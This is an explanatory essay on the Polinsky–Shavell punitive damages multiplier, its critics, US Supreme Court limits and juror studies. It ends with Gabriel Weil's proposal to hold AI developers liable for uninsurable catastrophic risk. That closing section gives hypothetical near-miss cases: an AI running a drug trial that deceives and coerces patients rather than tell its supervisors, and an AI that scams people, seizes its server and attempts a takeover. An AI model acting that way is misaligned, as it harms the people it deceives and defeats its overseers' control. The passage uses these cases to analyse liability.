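# The Polinsky–Shavell Punitive Damages Multiplier and AI Liability

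## The multiplier rule and the assumptions it needs

Punitive damages are money that a court orders a defendant to pay on top of what the defendant owes for the harm itself. American courts have long struggled to decide when to award them and how large they should be. In 1998 the law and economics scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky of Stanford and Steven Shavell of Harvard proposed that total damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that the injurer will have to pay for it. An injurer with a one-in-four chance of paying would owe four times the harm, so the "multiplier" would be four. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil later built on this reasoning in a proposal about AI developers, whose systems might do harm too large for any lawsuit to recover. The rule comes from the theory of ordinary accidents, where it is easiest to follow.

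### Tort suits and damages

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue. The victim starts the suit, pays for it (or finds a lawyer who will take a share of the winnings), and keeps the money if it succeeds. Compensatory damages make up for the harm the victim suffered. Punitive damages are an additional amount meant to deter or punish.

Under negligence, an injurer owes damages only for harm that reasonable care would have avoided. Under strict liability, the injurer owes damages for the harm it caused, however careful it was. For example, a company that damages a neighbour's house by blasting with dynamite is liable even if the blasting was sensible. American law calls manufacturers "strictly" liable for defective products, but when the alleged defect is a dangerous design, the court has to judge whether the design was good enough. The Stanford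 law professor Richard Craswell pointed out that an economist would call that negligence. In *Deterrence and Damages*, Craswell (1999) thought that most bodies of law are negligence regimes in this sense. This matters because the multiplier works most cleanly under strict liability.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose an injurer spends *x* on care, and that more care lowers the chance of an accident, *a(x)*. An accident does harm *H*. Society as a whole bears the cost of care plus the expected harm:

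*x + a(x) · H*

The best level of care makes this sum as small as possible. At that level, the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm, and another dollar would prevent less than that.

The injurer does a different sum. After an accident the injurer pays damages *D* only with probability *p*, the chance that someone identifies the injurer, sues and collects. So the injurer minimises:

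*x + a(x) · p · D*

The two expressions agree when *p · D = H*, that is, when

*D = H / p*

If the court awards only *H*, the injurer behaves as though the harm were *pH* and takes too little care. The compensatory part of *D* is *H*, so the punitive part is *H/p − H*, or *H(1 − p)/p*. Punitive damages are zero when *p* is 1, equal to compensatory damages when *p* is 0.5, and 99 times compensatory damages when *p* is 0.01.

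The idea is much older than 1998. Craswell found an early version in the work of Cesare Beccaria, the eighteenth-century Italian writer on criminal law, and a more explicit one in that of the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The economist Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime and punishment brought it into modern economics. Several legal scholars had already applied it to punitive damages when Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, developed it into a full set of principles for courts.

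Craswell adapted a numerical example from Polinsky and Shavell's article. A firm has a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would cause $6 million in damage. It could change its operations to reduce the damage to $5 million, with the chance of a leak still at 1%. This would lower expected harm from $60,000 to $50,000, so the change is worth making if it costs less than $10,000.

A firm that always pays for its leaks will make that same calculation. If it pays only 25% of the time, its expected liability is $15,000 without the alteration and $12,500 with it, a saving of $2,500. It will turn down an alteration that costs $6,000, although society would gain a net $4,000 from it. If the court multiplies damages by four, the firm owes $24 million without the alteration, or $20 million with it, when it is caught. Its expected liability returns to $60,000 and $50,000, so the alteration again saves it $10,000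 in expected liability.

Under strict liability, the multiplier also corrects how much the firm does, not just how carefully it does it. A haulage company that pays for only a quarter of its accidents will run too many lorries, however carefully it drives them. If damages are set at four times the harm, the company's expected damages for each extra journey equal the harm that journey is expected to cause. A negligence rule doesn't limit activity in this way, because a company that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

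### What the rule implies for courts

Polinsky and Shavell concluded that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The size of the harm does not justify punitive damages, because compensatory damages already grow with the harm.

The Exxon Valdez oil spill shows how far the formula departs from practice. The appeal on which Judge Kleinfeld wrote concerned a $5 billion punitive award. A supertanker aground on the Alaskan coast is very hard to conceal, and its owner had little prospect of avoiding a lawsuit. With *p* close to one, the formula gives a punitive award close to zero, whatever a jury thinks of the conduct that led to the spill.

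A company's wealth also has little role. Two companies that do the same harm and run the same chance of paying for it should pay the same. If the richer one owed more, it would have reason to spend more than a dollar to prevent a dollar of harm. Reprehensibility doesn't matter either, because the formula contains only *H* and *p*. Concealment still counts, but only through its effect on *p*. All this fits poorly with American law. Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, observed that the Supreme Court has all but rejected deterrence in favour of retribution.

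Polinsky and Shavell also allow a second reason for punitive damages, unrelated to the chance of escaping liability. The formula sets a price on harm, so anyone who gains more than *H* from an act will do it and pay. That is the right result when the gain is a real benefit, such as useful goods from a risky factory, but not when it is the pleasure of hurting somebody. If society gives that pleasure no weight, damages have to be high enough to offset it, even when the injurer was certain to be caught.

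Polinsky and Shavell treated punishment as a separate goal from deterrence, and doubted that punitive damages against companies achieve it. The money often comes from shareholders and customers, while the employees at fault are punished no more than they would be without the damages. This problem does not arise when the defendant is an individual.

Craswell reports two further positions that follow from applying *H/p*. Polinsky and Shavell objected to legal caps on awards, because the correct multiple can be very large when *p* is low. They also declined to use punitive damages to make up for losses that courts leave out of compensation. They thought that measuring such losses often costs too much, and that where it does not, courts would do better to compensate for them directly.

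### The assumptions

The derivation assumes that *p* does not change when the injurer takes more care or when the court raises the award. It also assumes that the court knows *H* and *p*, that the injurer can pay *H/p*, and that lawsuits cost nothing. Finally, it assumes that people are risk-neutral, meaning that they mind a one-in-four chance of losing $20 million as much as a certain loss of $5 million.

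Of these, knowledge of *p* is the most obvious practical worry. Craswell thought a rough estimate possible in many cases, and noted that the rule needs fewer facts than its rivals. But every defendant in court has already been found and sued, so a jury that looks at the evidence this defendant left behind will put *p* at one. The relevant figure is the chance of being found and sued when the injurer chose how much care to take. Injurers act on their own belief about that chance, so a court that estimates the true *p* perfectly can still set the wrong multiplier if companies misjudge it.

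Craswell also repeated Polinsky and Shavell's point that jury errors may not matter if they cancel out on average. But the errors must cancel out in the award, and errors that cancel out in estimates of *p* may not do so there, because the multiplier is 1/*p*. Suppose *p* is 25% and juries are equally likely to guess 15% or 35%. Their guesses are right on average, but the multipliers are about 6.7 and 2.9, which average nearly 4.8 instead of four. The problem gets worse as *p* gets smaller. A jury that cannot distinguish a 1% chance from a 2% chance could set the multiplier at either 100 or 50.

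Uncertainty over *p* also gives the parties a large financial stake in disputing it. If the harm is $5 million, a defendant who persuades the court to raise its estimate from 20% to 25% reduces total damages from $25 million to $20 million. The $5 million saved equals the full amount of compensatory damages.

The multiplier rule assumes that the defendant can pay, since a $20 million judgment deters a firm with $10 million in assets no more than a $10 million judgment does.

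Risk-neutrality is a reasonable assumption for a large company with diversified shareholders, but less so for its customers. When the victims of a defect are also the buyers, the company passes its expected liability on to them in the price. Quadrupling damages also quadruples that part of the price, in return for a larger payout to the few buyers who sue and win. For risk-averse buyers, simulations in Craswell's *Damage Multipliers in Market Relationships* (1996) suggested cutting the multiplier by roughly 4 to 40 percent. Risk aversion is therefore more a reason to adjust the rule than to reject it. The assumptions that *p* is fixed and that suing is free are more serious problems.

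### When worse conduct is more likely to be punished

In the toxic-leak example the firm pays 25% of the time whether its leak is large or small, but real enforcement seldom works that way. Craswell considered it normal for *p* to rise with the gravity of the offence. Investigators put more effort into tracing a large leak, victims with heavy losses have more reason to hire a lawyer, and a court applying a negligence standard is more likely to find against a defendant who fell far short of the standard than against one who nearly met it. He allowed for exceptions. Whether the police catch a speeding driver depends mostly on whether an officer happens to be there, and some serious offenders take greater pains to hide.

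This changes the incentive, because taking care now reduces the harm the firm does and also makes the firm less likely to pay for the harm it still causes.

Suppose, for the same two leaks, that the firm pays for a $6 million leak 30% of the time and for a $5 million leak 20% of the time. The 1% chance of a leak affects every figure equally, so the figures here are per leak. Care saves society $1 million. The table shows what care saves the firm under different rules.

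| Damages rule | Award for the $6m leak | Award for the $5m leak | Expected payment, $6m leak | Expected payment, $5m leak | Firm's saving from care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $6m | $5m | $1.8m | $1.0m | $0.8m |
| Flat multiplier of 4 | $24m | $20m | $7.2m | $4.0m | $3.2m |
| Flat multiplier of 1.25 | $7.5m | $6.25m | $2.25m | $1.25m | $1.0m |
| Multiplier of 1/*p* in each case | $20m | $25m | $6.0m | $5.0m | $1.0m |

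Compensatory damages alone give the firm $0.8 million of the $1 million incentive it should have, even though it usually escapes liability. With a flat multiplier of four, which looks about right for an average *p* near 25%, the firm would spend up to $3.2 million to prevent $1 million of harm.

The right flat multiplier for care is the change in harm divided by the change in the firm's expected compensatory payment, which here is 1 / (1.8 − 1.0), or 1.25. The multiplier can be lower. In Craswell's figures, compensation alone gives the correct incentive if care cuts the firm's chance of paying from 25% to 10%. If care cuts it to 5% instead, the best flat multiplier is 0.8, so the court should award less than the harm.

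With a multiplier of 1.25, however, the careful firm expects to pay only $1.25 million for a leak that does $5 million of damage, so it will engage in too much of the activity that produces leaks. Only the last row of the table produces the right level of both care and activity. In that row, the court calculates *p* separately for each defendant, so the careful firm's lower *p* gives it a higher multiplier. Craswell likened this to a tax on improvement, which cancels the extra reward for being harder to punish.

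Oddly, it also makes the firm that took precautions pay more ($25 million) than the one that did not ($20 million). The careful firm is still better off on average because it pays less often, but a newspaper reader would see only the two verdicts.

Craswell concluded that the multiplier rule is sufficient for good deterrence but almost never necessary. Polinsky and Shavell would have had to concede little to accept this, since their rule was case-by-case from the start and they too objected to flat multipliers. But the criticism weakens the rule in practice, because a court without good evidence on one defendant will tend to use an industry average, and a multiplier based on an average is a flat multiplier. In one of Craswell's examples, some defendants face a 25% chance of paying and others 10%, and the average is 20%. Applying a multiplier of five to all of them creates an incentive five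 times too strong.

If courts applied a negligence rule without error, damages would not need to be set precisely. A firm that met the standard would owe nothing, so any award that made compliance cheaper than violation would work. But courts do make errors, and when a careful firm might still be held liable, the exact size of the award matters again.

### When lawsuits cost money

A victim who would win $1,000 and spend $1,500 on the case does not sue. This lowers *p* just as a hidden injurer does, but the remedy differs because a larger award will lead that victim to sue, which raises *p*. *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* (Hylton and Miceli, 2002) gives an example in which one victim in ten sues, so the formula calls for a multiplier of ten. If awards ten times as large persuade every victim to sue, the injurer pays ten times the harm in every case, because the court based the multiplier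 on the earlier *p*.

The correct multiplier therefore depends largely on why injurers escape liability. Hylton and Miceli assumed that every victim knows whom to sue and that only cost keeps some from suing. They suggested treating concealment as a special case in which finding the injurer is one more cost of suing. That works if a paid investigator could trace the injurer. But if nobody could trace the injurer at any price, higher awards do not change *p*, and the correct multiplier is still *1/p*.

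Litigation costs raise a second problem, since lawyers' time is itself a loss to society. Hylton and Miceli separated the goal of making injurers bear the full cost of their conduct, including the lawsuits it causes, from the goal of minimising the total cost of harm, precautions and litigation. The two goals coincide when lawsuits cost nothing.

Hylton and Miceli showed the difference with a numerical example. An accident has a 75% chance of happening without care and a 25% chance with it. Care costs $20, the victim's loss is $100, and a suit costs each side $61. If victims cannot sue, the injurer takes no care and the expected total cost is $75. If they can sue, the injurer takes care, but accidents that still happen lead to suits, so the expected total cost is $20 + 0.25 × ($100 + $122), or $75.50. Care produces a net saving of $30, but the lawsuits needed to induce it have an expected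 cost of $30.50. The best multiplier in this example is therefore one low enough that nobody sues. More generally, Hylton and Miceli proved that in their model the multiplier that minimises total cost is always lower than the one that makes injurers bear all the costs.

Hylton and Miceli then estimated the higher of the two for the American tort system, using data that the RAND Corporation gathered in the 1980s. Accident victims lost about $176 billion in medical bills and earnings, and those who sued spent about $8 billion on litigation. Victims recovered about $68 billion through lawsuits, workers' compensation and early settlements. Their losses, including the cost of suing, were therefore about 2.7 times what they recovered. Larger awards would prompt more claims and lower that ratio, so the right multiplier should lie between one and 2.7. Hylton and Miceli settled on roughly two. The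 simple formula would have given at least ten, because only about one injury in ten led to a claim.

The estimate of two is rough. It is taken from near the middle of a range, and it depends heavily on what counts as payment by the injurer. Counting only lawsuits, the same method gives about 4.5. The loss figure also leaves out deaths and seems to include accidents for which only the victim was responsible. Still, the estimate could be off by a good deal and remain below ten, at least for everyday accidents where cost is the main reason victims don't sue.

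Polinsky and Shavell, who proposed the 1998 rule, went further in the same direction in *Costly Litigation and Optimal Damages* (2012). They observed that the parties spend more on a case when more money is at stake, so lower damages save legal costs. The best award can therefore fall anywhere between zero and the harm plus the victim's costs. In their worked example, each side has fixed costs of $2,500. For a harm of $10,000, the best award is $12,500 if those are the only legal costs, but $5,459 if each side also spends 30 cents for every dollar of damages.

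In that model, the victim always knows who the injurer is and would certainly win a suit, so there is no chance of escape for a multiplier to offset. When the injurer may go unidentified and litigation is costly, the award rises by a factor of *1/p* and falls by whatever the larger award would add to legal costs.

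## Why courts and juries set punitive damages by blame

Under the multiplier rule, a company that hurts someone in plain view owes no punitive damages, however badly it behaved. Most people reject that result when researchers ask them about it. American courts mostly reject it too. They treat punitive damages as punishment and look above all at how blameworthy the defendant was.

### The case for punishing blame

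The idea of tying damages to blame goes back at least to Roman law, which made some wrongdoers pay for the insult to the victim rather than for any loss, as Calandrillo notes in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*. In 1974 the US Supreme Court described punitive damages as "private fines levied by civil juries" to punish reprehensible conduct and deter it.

*Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 1999) presents an invented case that shows the appeal of the retributive view. Tom Johnson, a construction worker, is badly injured because his employer took none of the obvious precautions against serious risks to life. A jury awards him $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages. The judge strikes out the $300,000 because Johnson was always going to sue and recover his losses. The ruling is sound as deterrence theory, but the employer now owes no more than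 it would have owed for a moment's inattention. On the retributive view, the $50,000 only repairs Johnson's loss, and the punitive award expresses the community's condemnation of the employer's contempt for his life.

The same view objects to high multipliers for mild faults. Suppose a firm falls slightly short of reasonable care, and its pollution is so hard to trace that it pays only 5% of the time. The rule makes it pay twenty times the harm, while nineteen similar firms may pay nothing, although the difficulty of tracing its pollution doesn't make it more to blame. An economist will answer that every firm faced the same odds when it chose how much care to take, so each pays the right amount on average. A retributivist doesn't think that is enough, because the firm in court has to deserve the judgment against it.

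The weakness of the retributive view is that it provides no way to convert blame into dollars. Jurors can use it to judge a reckless employer more blameworthy than a careless polluter, but not to decide whether the recklessness warrants $300,000 or $30 million. In much of its work on punitive damages, the Supreme Court has tried to contain that problem.

### The Supreme Court's limits

The Supreme Court has relied mainly on the Due Process Clause, which bars states from imposing "grossly excessive" punishments. To see how each decision affects the multiplier, suppose a defendant causes $100,000 of harm and has a 5% chance of having to pay for it. The rule sets a multiplier of 20, so total damages are $2 million, of which $1.9 million is punitive. Courts compare punitive damages with compensatory damages, so the ratio they consider would be 19 to 1.

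The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a much higher ratio in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO had claimed oil and gas rights, knowing that another company had good title to them. The jury awarded $19,000 in actual damages and $10 million in punitive damages, over 500 times as much. The justices who joined the leading opinion considered the millions of dollars that the scheme could have cost its victims if it had succeeded. A court may therefore compare punitive damages with the harm that the conduct threatened as well as the harm it did.

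The U.S. Supreme Court first struck down a punitive award as excessive in *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996). Ira Gore, an Alabama doctor, discovered that BMW had repainted his new car before selling it to him. The jury put his loss at $4,000 and added $4 million in punitive damages. His lawyers had reached that figure by something close to the multiplier rule. BMW had sold 983 repainted cars as new, so they multiplied $4,000 by about 1,000. Alabama's highest court cut the award to $2 million, which was still 500 times the loss.

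The justices found $2 million grossly excessive and gave lower courts three guideposts: how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of the punitive award to the harm, and the fines available for similar misconduct (in Alabama, $2,000). They also held that Alabama could not punish BMW for sales in other states, and only 14 of the 983 cars were sold in Alabama. If Gore was the only one of those 14 buyers to recover, the multiplier rule gives $52,000 in punitive damages. Alabama's court later reduced the punitive award to $50,000. A multiplier of 20 could therefore be allowed under this decision, and the justices even said that a higher ratio may be justified where an injury is hard to detect. But the plaintiff has to derive the multiplier from wrongs within the state.

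In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused in bad faith to settle a claim against its own customers, the Campbells. A Utah jury awarded them $145 million in punitive damages and $2.6 million in compensation, and the trial judge cut the compensation to $1 million. Utah's highest court defended the $145 million partly on the ground that State Farm would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. The US Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. It called the reprehensibility of the defendant's conduct the most important factor, wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional, and suggested that even four to one might be close to the constitutional limit.

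At a nine-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, the firm in the example owes $1 million in total. Since it pays only 5% of the time, it expects to pay $50,000 for a harm of $100,000, half of what deterrence requires. At four to one, it expects to pay $25,000, a quarter of what deterrence requires.

In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit, although it may treat that harm as evidence of how reprehensible the conduct was. An Oregon jury had ordered the tobacco company to pay a smoker's widow $79.5 million in punitive damages. The holding seriously weakens the case for the multiplier in court, because the usual argument for a multiplier of 20 is that nineteen other victims never collected. A lawyer could still argue from the odds that the defendant would have escaped liability for this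 one wrong, without counting other victims, but it would be hard to keep jurors from thinking about them.

The tightest limit came in *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), over the *Exxon Valdez* spill. An appeals court had already halved the jury's $5 billion award. The Supreme Court reduced it again, to about $507.5 million, by capping punitive damages at the amount of compensation. Under that cap, the firm in the example pays $200,000 when caught, so on average it pays a tenth of the harm. The ruling applies only to maritime law, where the Court was making the rule itself instead of reviewing a state's. The Court based the cap on the median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in samples of past verdicts. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, found no sound scientific basis for using that median as an upper bound. A median describes the typical ratio, and half of the verdicts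 lie above it.

### The motel bedbugs

Some lower courts still consider the chance that a defendant will escape liability. The best-known example is an opinion by Judge Richard Posner, whose 1972 textbook had given escape from liability as a reason for punitive damages. The case began in 1998, when an exterminator found bedbugs in several rooms of a Motel 6 in Chicago and offered to spray the whole building for $500. The motel refused. Over the next two years guests complained of bites and demanded refunds, and the management told desk clerks to call the insects "ticks". One guest had to change rooms three times. In November 2000, on a night when it filled 190 of its 191 rooms, the motel put a brother and sister in a room that it had marked as unfit to rent until treated.

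In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging, Inc.*, the jury awarded each plaintiff $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of 37.2 to 1. The motel appealed, arguing that *State Farm* limited punitive damages to $20,000 each. Posner (2003) upheld the full amount. He did not read *State Farm*'s language about single-digit ratios as a strict rule, and he argued that a wrongdoer caught only half the time should pay twice as much when caught. The motel had profited by hiding its bedbug infestation.

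Posner's figure of one-half is only an illustration, and it would justify $5,000 in punitive damages for each guest. The multiplier rule produces the jury's figure only if about one bitten guest in 38 could be expected to recover damages. That rate isn't absurd for a motel that gave guests refunds to keep them quiet, but Posner didn't estimate it. He thought the jury had probably arrived at $191,000 per guest by allowing $1,000 for each of the motel's 191 rooms, and he called the precise number arbitrary.

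Posner relied mostly on other reasons. The harm was small and hard to quantify. If only $20,000 each in punitive damages had been at stake, the guests might not have found a lawyer willing to take on a rich and stubborn defendant. The city could have revoked the motel's licence, which would have cost the motel more than the award did. Posner also accepted that punitive damages should be proportional to the wrongfulness of the conduct, and treated a very low chance of detection as a qualification to that principle. He added that these considerations matter less when the injury is a billion-dollar oil spill. *Mathias* is therefore a precedent for large ratios in cases of small harm, where even a ratio of 37 produces a sum that a motel chain can easily pay.

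### What jurors do with the odds of detection

If courts adopted the multiplier rule, juries would usually have to apply it. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), a study of 899 people eligible for jury service, found that people of different races, sexes, incomes and ages largely agreed on which defendants in product cases deserved more punishment, but agreed far less on the dollar amounts.

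Schkade and colleagues then tested whether the chance of detection affects the size of punitive awards. They gave 699 jury-eligible residents of Phoenix, Arizona, three injury cases each: a child poisoned by pills from a bottle falsely labelled childproof, a patient hurt by a hasty surgeon, and a driver injured when his steering failed. In every case the victim had already won $200,000 in compensation from a company with annual profits of about $150 million. The only number that varied was how often companies end up paying in such situations, which was one time in 100, one in 10 or one in 5. The table compares the jurors' awards with those the multiplier rule would give. The averages are taken on a logarithmic scale so that a few enormous awards don't dominate them.

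| How often the company pays | Punitive damages under the rule | Average award by mock jurors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $19.8 million | $894,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.8 million | $973,000 |
| 1 in 5 | $800,000 | $1,012,000 |

The differences between the jurors' awards are not statistically significant, and they are in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. Jurors came close to the rule when the chance of detection was one in 5, apparently by accident, but their awards were too low by a factor of 22 when it was one in 100. The instructions mentioned deterrence, but nobody explained why a low chance of detection should raise the award, so the jurors may not have seen the connection.

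For a second study, the researchers chose 84 students at the University of Chicago Law School because first-year courses there teach deterrence theory. About 84% disagreed with the judge who struck out the punitive damages in the Johnson case, and 75% rejected a proposal for the tax authority to set higher penalties in Utah, which had fewer agents to catch cheats, than in California. The wording may have influenced both results, because the employer was described as "grotesquely reckless" and the tax proposal treated citizens of two states unequally. The researchers did not ask the students whether a judge should raise an award because the wrongdoer would probably have escaped, which is the more common use of the multiplier.

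In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics* (2000), W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who studies risk, gave 353 jury-eligible citizens the formula and asked them to apply it to a series of cases. Only a small minority reached the correct amounts. When they also saw a figure suggested by the plaintiff's lawyer, or press reports of similar awards, they tended to drop the formula and work from those figures. This is a serious defect in a rule meant to constrain awards, because plaintiffs' lawyers have every reason to suggest large numbers.

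Exxon helped fund the 1997 study and the Phoenix experiment while appealing its own punitive award, and both papers disclose this. Several of these researchers later collected their experiments in a book that argued for taking decisions about punitive damages away from juries. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, did not dismiss the work because of its funding and accepted most of the findings, but objected that the book measured jurors against optimal deterrence and ignored retribution, which punitive damages are also supposed to serve. In one experiment, 84% of participants awarded punitive damages against an airline that had skipped a repair costing more than the accidents it would have prevented, though an economist would not consider the airline negligent. Neil Vidmar of Duke Law School was harsher, and accused the book of "avoidance, error and overreaching" in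 the subtitle of *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*.

Feigenson's objection is a good reason not to call jurors irrational, but it doesn't help the case for the multiplier. Jurors who care about what a defendant deserves have a reason to ignore *p*, the probability of being held liable, and instructing them to use it may not change their minds.

### Whether punitive damages deter

The economic case also assumes that companies respond to punitive damages. Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, tested this by comparing the four states that generally don't allow them (Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington) with the other states. If the threat of punitive damages makes companies more careful, those four states should be more dangerous.

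Between 1988 and 1992, the four states without punitive damages had 10.1 toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people. The rate was 10.8 in states that allow punitive damages but forbid companies to insure against them, where deterrence should be strongest. In both groups, 36% of industrial facilities reported reducing their toxic discharges. Accidental deaths ran at 31.0 per 100,000 in the four states and 35.1 elsewhere, a difference that could easily be chance. Insurance premiums did not differ significantly either. Viscusi found no deterrent effect after adjusting for differences such as income and industry, and he proposed abolishing punitive damages against companies in safety and environmental cases.

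The legal scholars Theodore Eisenberg and David Luban published criticisms in the same issue of the journal, and Viscusi answered them there. The design is limited because four states are a small sample, and a manufacturer that sells nationwide won't build a more dangerous product for a single state such as Nebraska. Total accidental deaths also include many that no company helped cause. Viscusi's evidence on chemical accidents is better because those accidents depend on how a local plant is run.

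Punitive damages are also rare. By Sharkey's 2013 figures, at most 5% of civil cases filed in state courts reach trial, and fewer than 5% of those end in punitive damages, which is less than one filed case in 400. The threat of punitive damages may still influence settlements, but an effect spread across so many cases might not show up in a state's accident rate.

Viscusi attributed the result to awards being too unpredictable to guide anyone. That doesn't quite follow, because even if juries picked amounts at random, a company that had fewer accidents would face fewer awards. Sunstein and colleagues made the related point that unpredictable awards need not be inefficient if companies can work out their average cost. And BMW did respond to the $4 million verdict for Gore, by starting to disclose every repair, however minor, throughout the country. It is unclear from the evidence whether punitive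 damages deter in general. Whether awards set at *1/p* would deter can't be known from it either, because no state has tried them.

### The economists' reply and the room left to the states

Calandrillo argues that the Court's approach is backwards and that courts should award punitive damages whenever a defendant had a real chance of escaping liability, even if the escape would have been luck and the conduct was not egregious. In Calandrillo's view, adding large sums because conduct was offensive leads firms to spend too much on precautions and raises prices, so people buy too little of useful products. Calandrillo would also abolish the Court's ceiling on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages.

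Even so, Calandrillo defended large punitive damages against Exxon, whose spill was impossible to miss, and contributed to a brief for the plaintiffs. He argued that maritime law barred compensation for much of the harm, including many fishing and tourism losses and emotional and cultural harm. Exxon would therefore have paid too little in compensatory damages even with *p* equal to one. Polinsky and Shavell preferred to fix such gaps by widening compensation, but the Court could not easily do that for losses the law already excluded.

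Another way to avoid the conflict is to stop calling the extra money punishment. In *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, Sharkey (2003) proposed that juries award ordinary compensation to the plaintiff and separate "societal" damages for other people whom the defendant harmed. In the BMW case, Gore would receive his $4,000, and the $52,000 would be societal damages for the losses of the other 13 Alabama buyers. The company would pay the same amount as under the multiplier, but the plaintiff would get no windfall. Eight states already had statutes that sent part of each punitive award to a public fund.

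*Philip Morris* later barred punishment for harm to people outside the lawsuit, which makes the change of label more important, though the Court has not ruled that a label is enough. The proposal also applies to fewer cases than the multiplier because it depends on real losses to identifiable people. It adds nothing when a company causes a single accident for which it would probably have escaped liability.

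State legislatures have some freedom over punitive damages because they are a matter of state law. In the BMW decision, the U.S. Supreme Court recognised that states have "considerable flexibility" over the level of awards, and began its review by asking what interests the state was pursuing. Sharkey concludes that a state could adopt economic deterrence as its purpose. It could then tell judges to consider the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability, or give that job to an agency not bound by jurors' intuitions, as Schkade and colleagues suggest, though federal courts would still review the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages.

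Legislatures have shown little interest in the economists' criteria for setting punitive damages. Viscusi found in 1998 that no state reform had used them and that most reforms only capped the amount. McMichael and Viscusi (2017), in *The Punitive Damages Calculus*, found that caps make awards smaller without affecting how often courts grant them.

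## Weil's proposal to charge AI developers for uninsurable risk

The multiplier applies to some AI harms just as it does to toxic leaks. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong advice about how much of a common medicine to take. Ten thousand people fall ill for a few days, and each loses $500 in wages and medical bills. Nearly all of them blame a virus, but one kept the conversation, sues the developer and wins. The total harm is $5 million, yet compensatory damages cost the developer only $500. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the rule sets damages at 10,000 times $500, so the developer pays for all the harm it did.

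Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, used the same odds in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He said victims might not sue because they may not know who caused the harm, or because the harm may be too small to be worth proving. In the second case, as with ordinary accidents, the multiplier should be lower because larger awards lead more victims to sue. If one victim's $5 million award leads 99 more to sue and win the same amount, the developer pays $500 million for $5 million of harm.

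In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil (2024) expected that victims could trace many AI harms to a particular system and company. If so, *p* will often be fairly high. He was more worried about harms that nobody could pay for.

### When no court can collect

Three kinds of harm are uninsurable in Weil's sense. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue. A lesser catastrophe might leave survivors but no working courts. Other harms would cost more than insurance could cover. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a million deaths would come to $10 trillion. Weil put the largest insurance policies at around $10 billion, which would cover 1,000 deaths.

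If AI caused human extinction, there would be no judgment against the developer, so *p* would be zero and *H/p* would be undefined. If it killed a million people, the developer would pay something before going bankrupt, but a company with $50 billion would cover only half a percent of the loss.

Weil illustrated the effect on incentives with a gamble that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. The developer's expected gain is $50 billion. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, the expected loss to everyone is $80 billion. A developer that counts only its own money will therefore take a gamble that society should turn down.

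In the draft article *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposed punitive damages that "pull forward" the liability for a catastrophe into cases where a court can still make the developer pay. According to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the article is now titled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* and is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

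### Near misses

Developers would pay after a near miss, a harm small enough for a court to deal with that shows the system could have done something far worse. Weil's main example is an AI system that a company uses to run a clinical trial of a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly. Instead of telling its human supervisors, it deceives some people into taking part and coerces others. Several become seriously ill and sue.

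The system pursued its goal in a way its developer didn't want, which AI researchers call misalignment. It did so on a small scale, perhaps because its goal was only to finish this trial, and getting caught afterwards wouldn't interfere with that. The developer presumably thought the system was aligned, or it would not have released it. Since the developer was wrong about that, it could hardly have been sure that the failure would be small. Weil would therefore make it pay for the patients' injuries and for the larger risk it took. If the developer could show good reason to be confident that the system's goals were narrow, the extra charge would be small.

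In another of Weil's examples, an AI system attempts a takeover and fails. It scams people online to gather resources and seizes control of the server it runs on before someone shuts it down. The scam victims can sue for their losses, which lets a court also charge the developer for the harm the system might have gone on to cause.

### Why Weil wants strict liability

Under negligence, the patients would have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil thinks they often couldn't, because nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe, and courts don't usually count "don't build it" as a precaution. When a driver hits a pedestrian, for example, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the driver needed such a heavy car. The patients would face the same difficulty if they claimed that the product's design was defective, because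 they would have to identify a reasonable alternative design.

Weil would have courts treat training and releasing AI systems with unpredictable abilities and uncontrollable goals as an "abnormally dangerous activity", a class that already includes blasting and keeping tigers under American law. The developer would then pay for the risk that remains after all reasonable care, which is the risk Weil most wants to charge for.

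Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, disputes this account of negligence, arguing that releasing a dangerous system can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan doubts that a developer could persuade a jury by arguing that nobody could have predicted its model's behaviour.

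Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability works badly when a harm would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, it loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, a developer that chose the safer release might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care, and it would then owe nothing.

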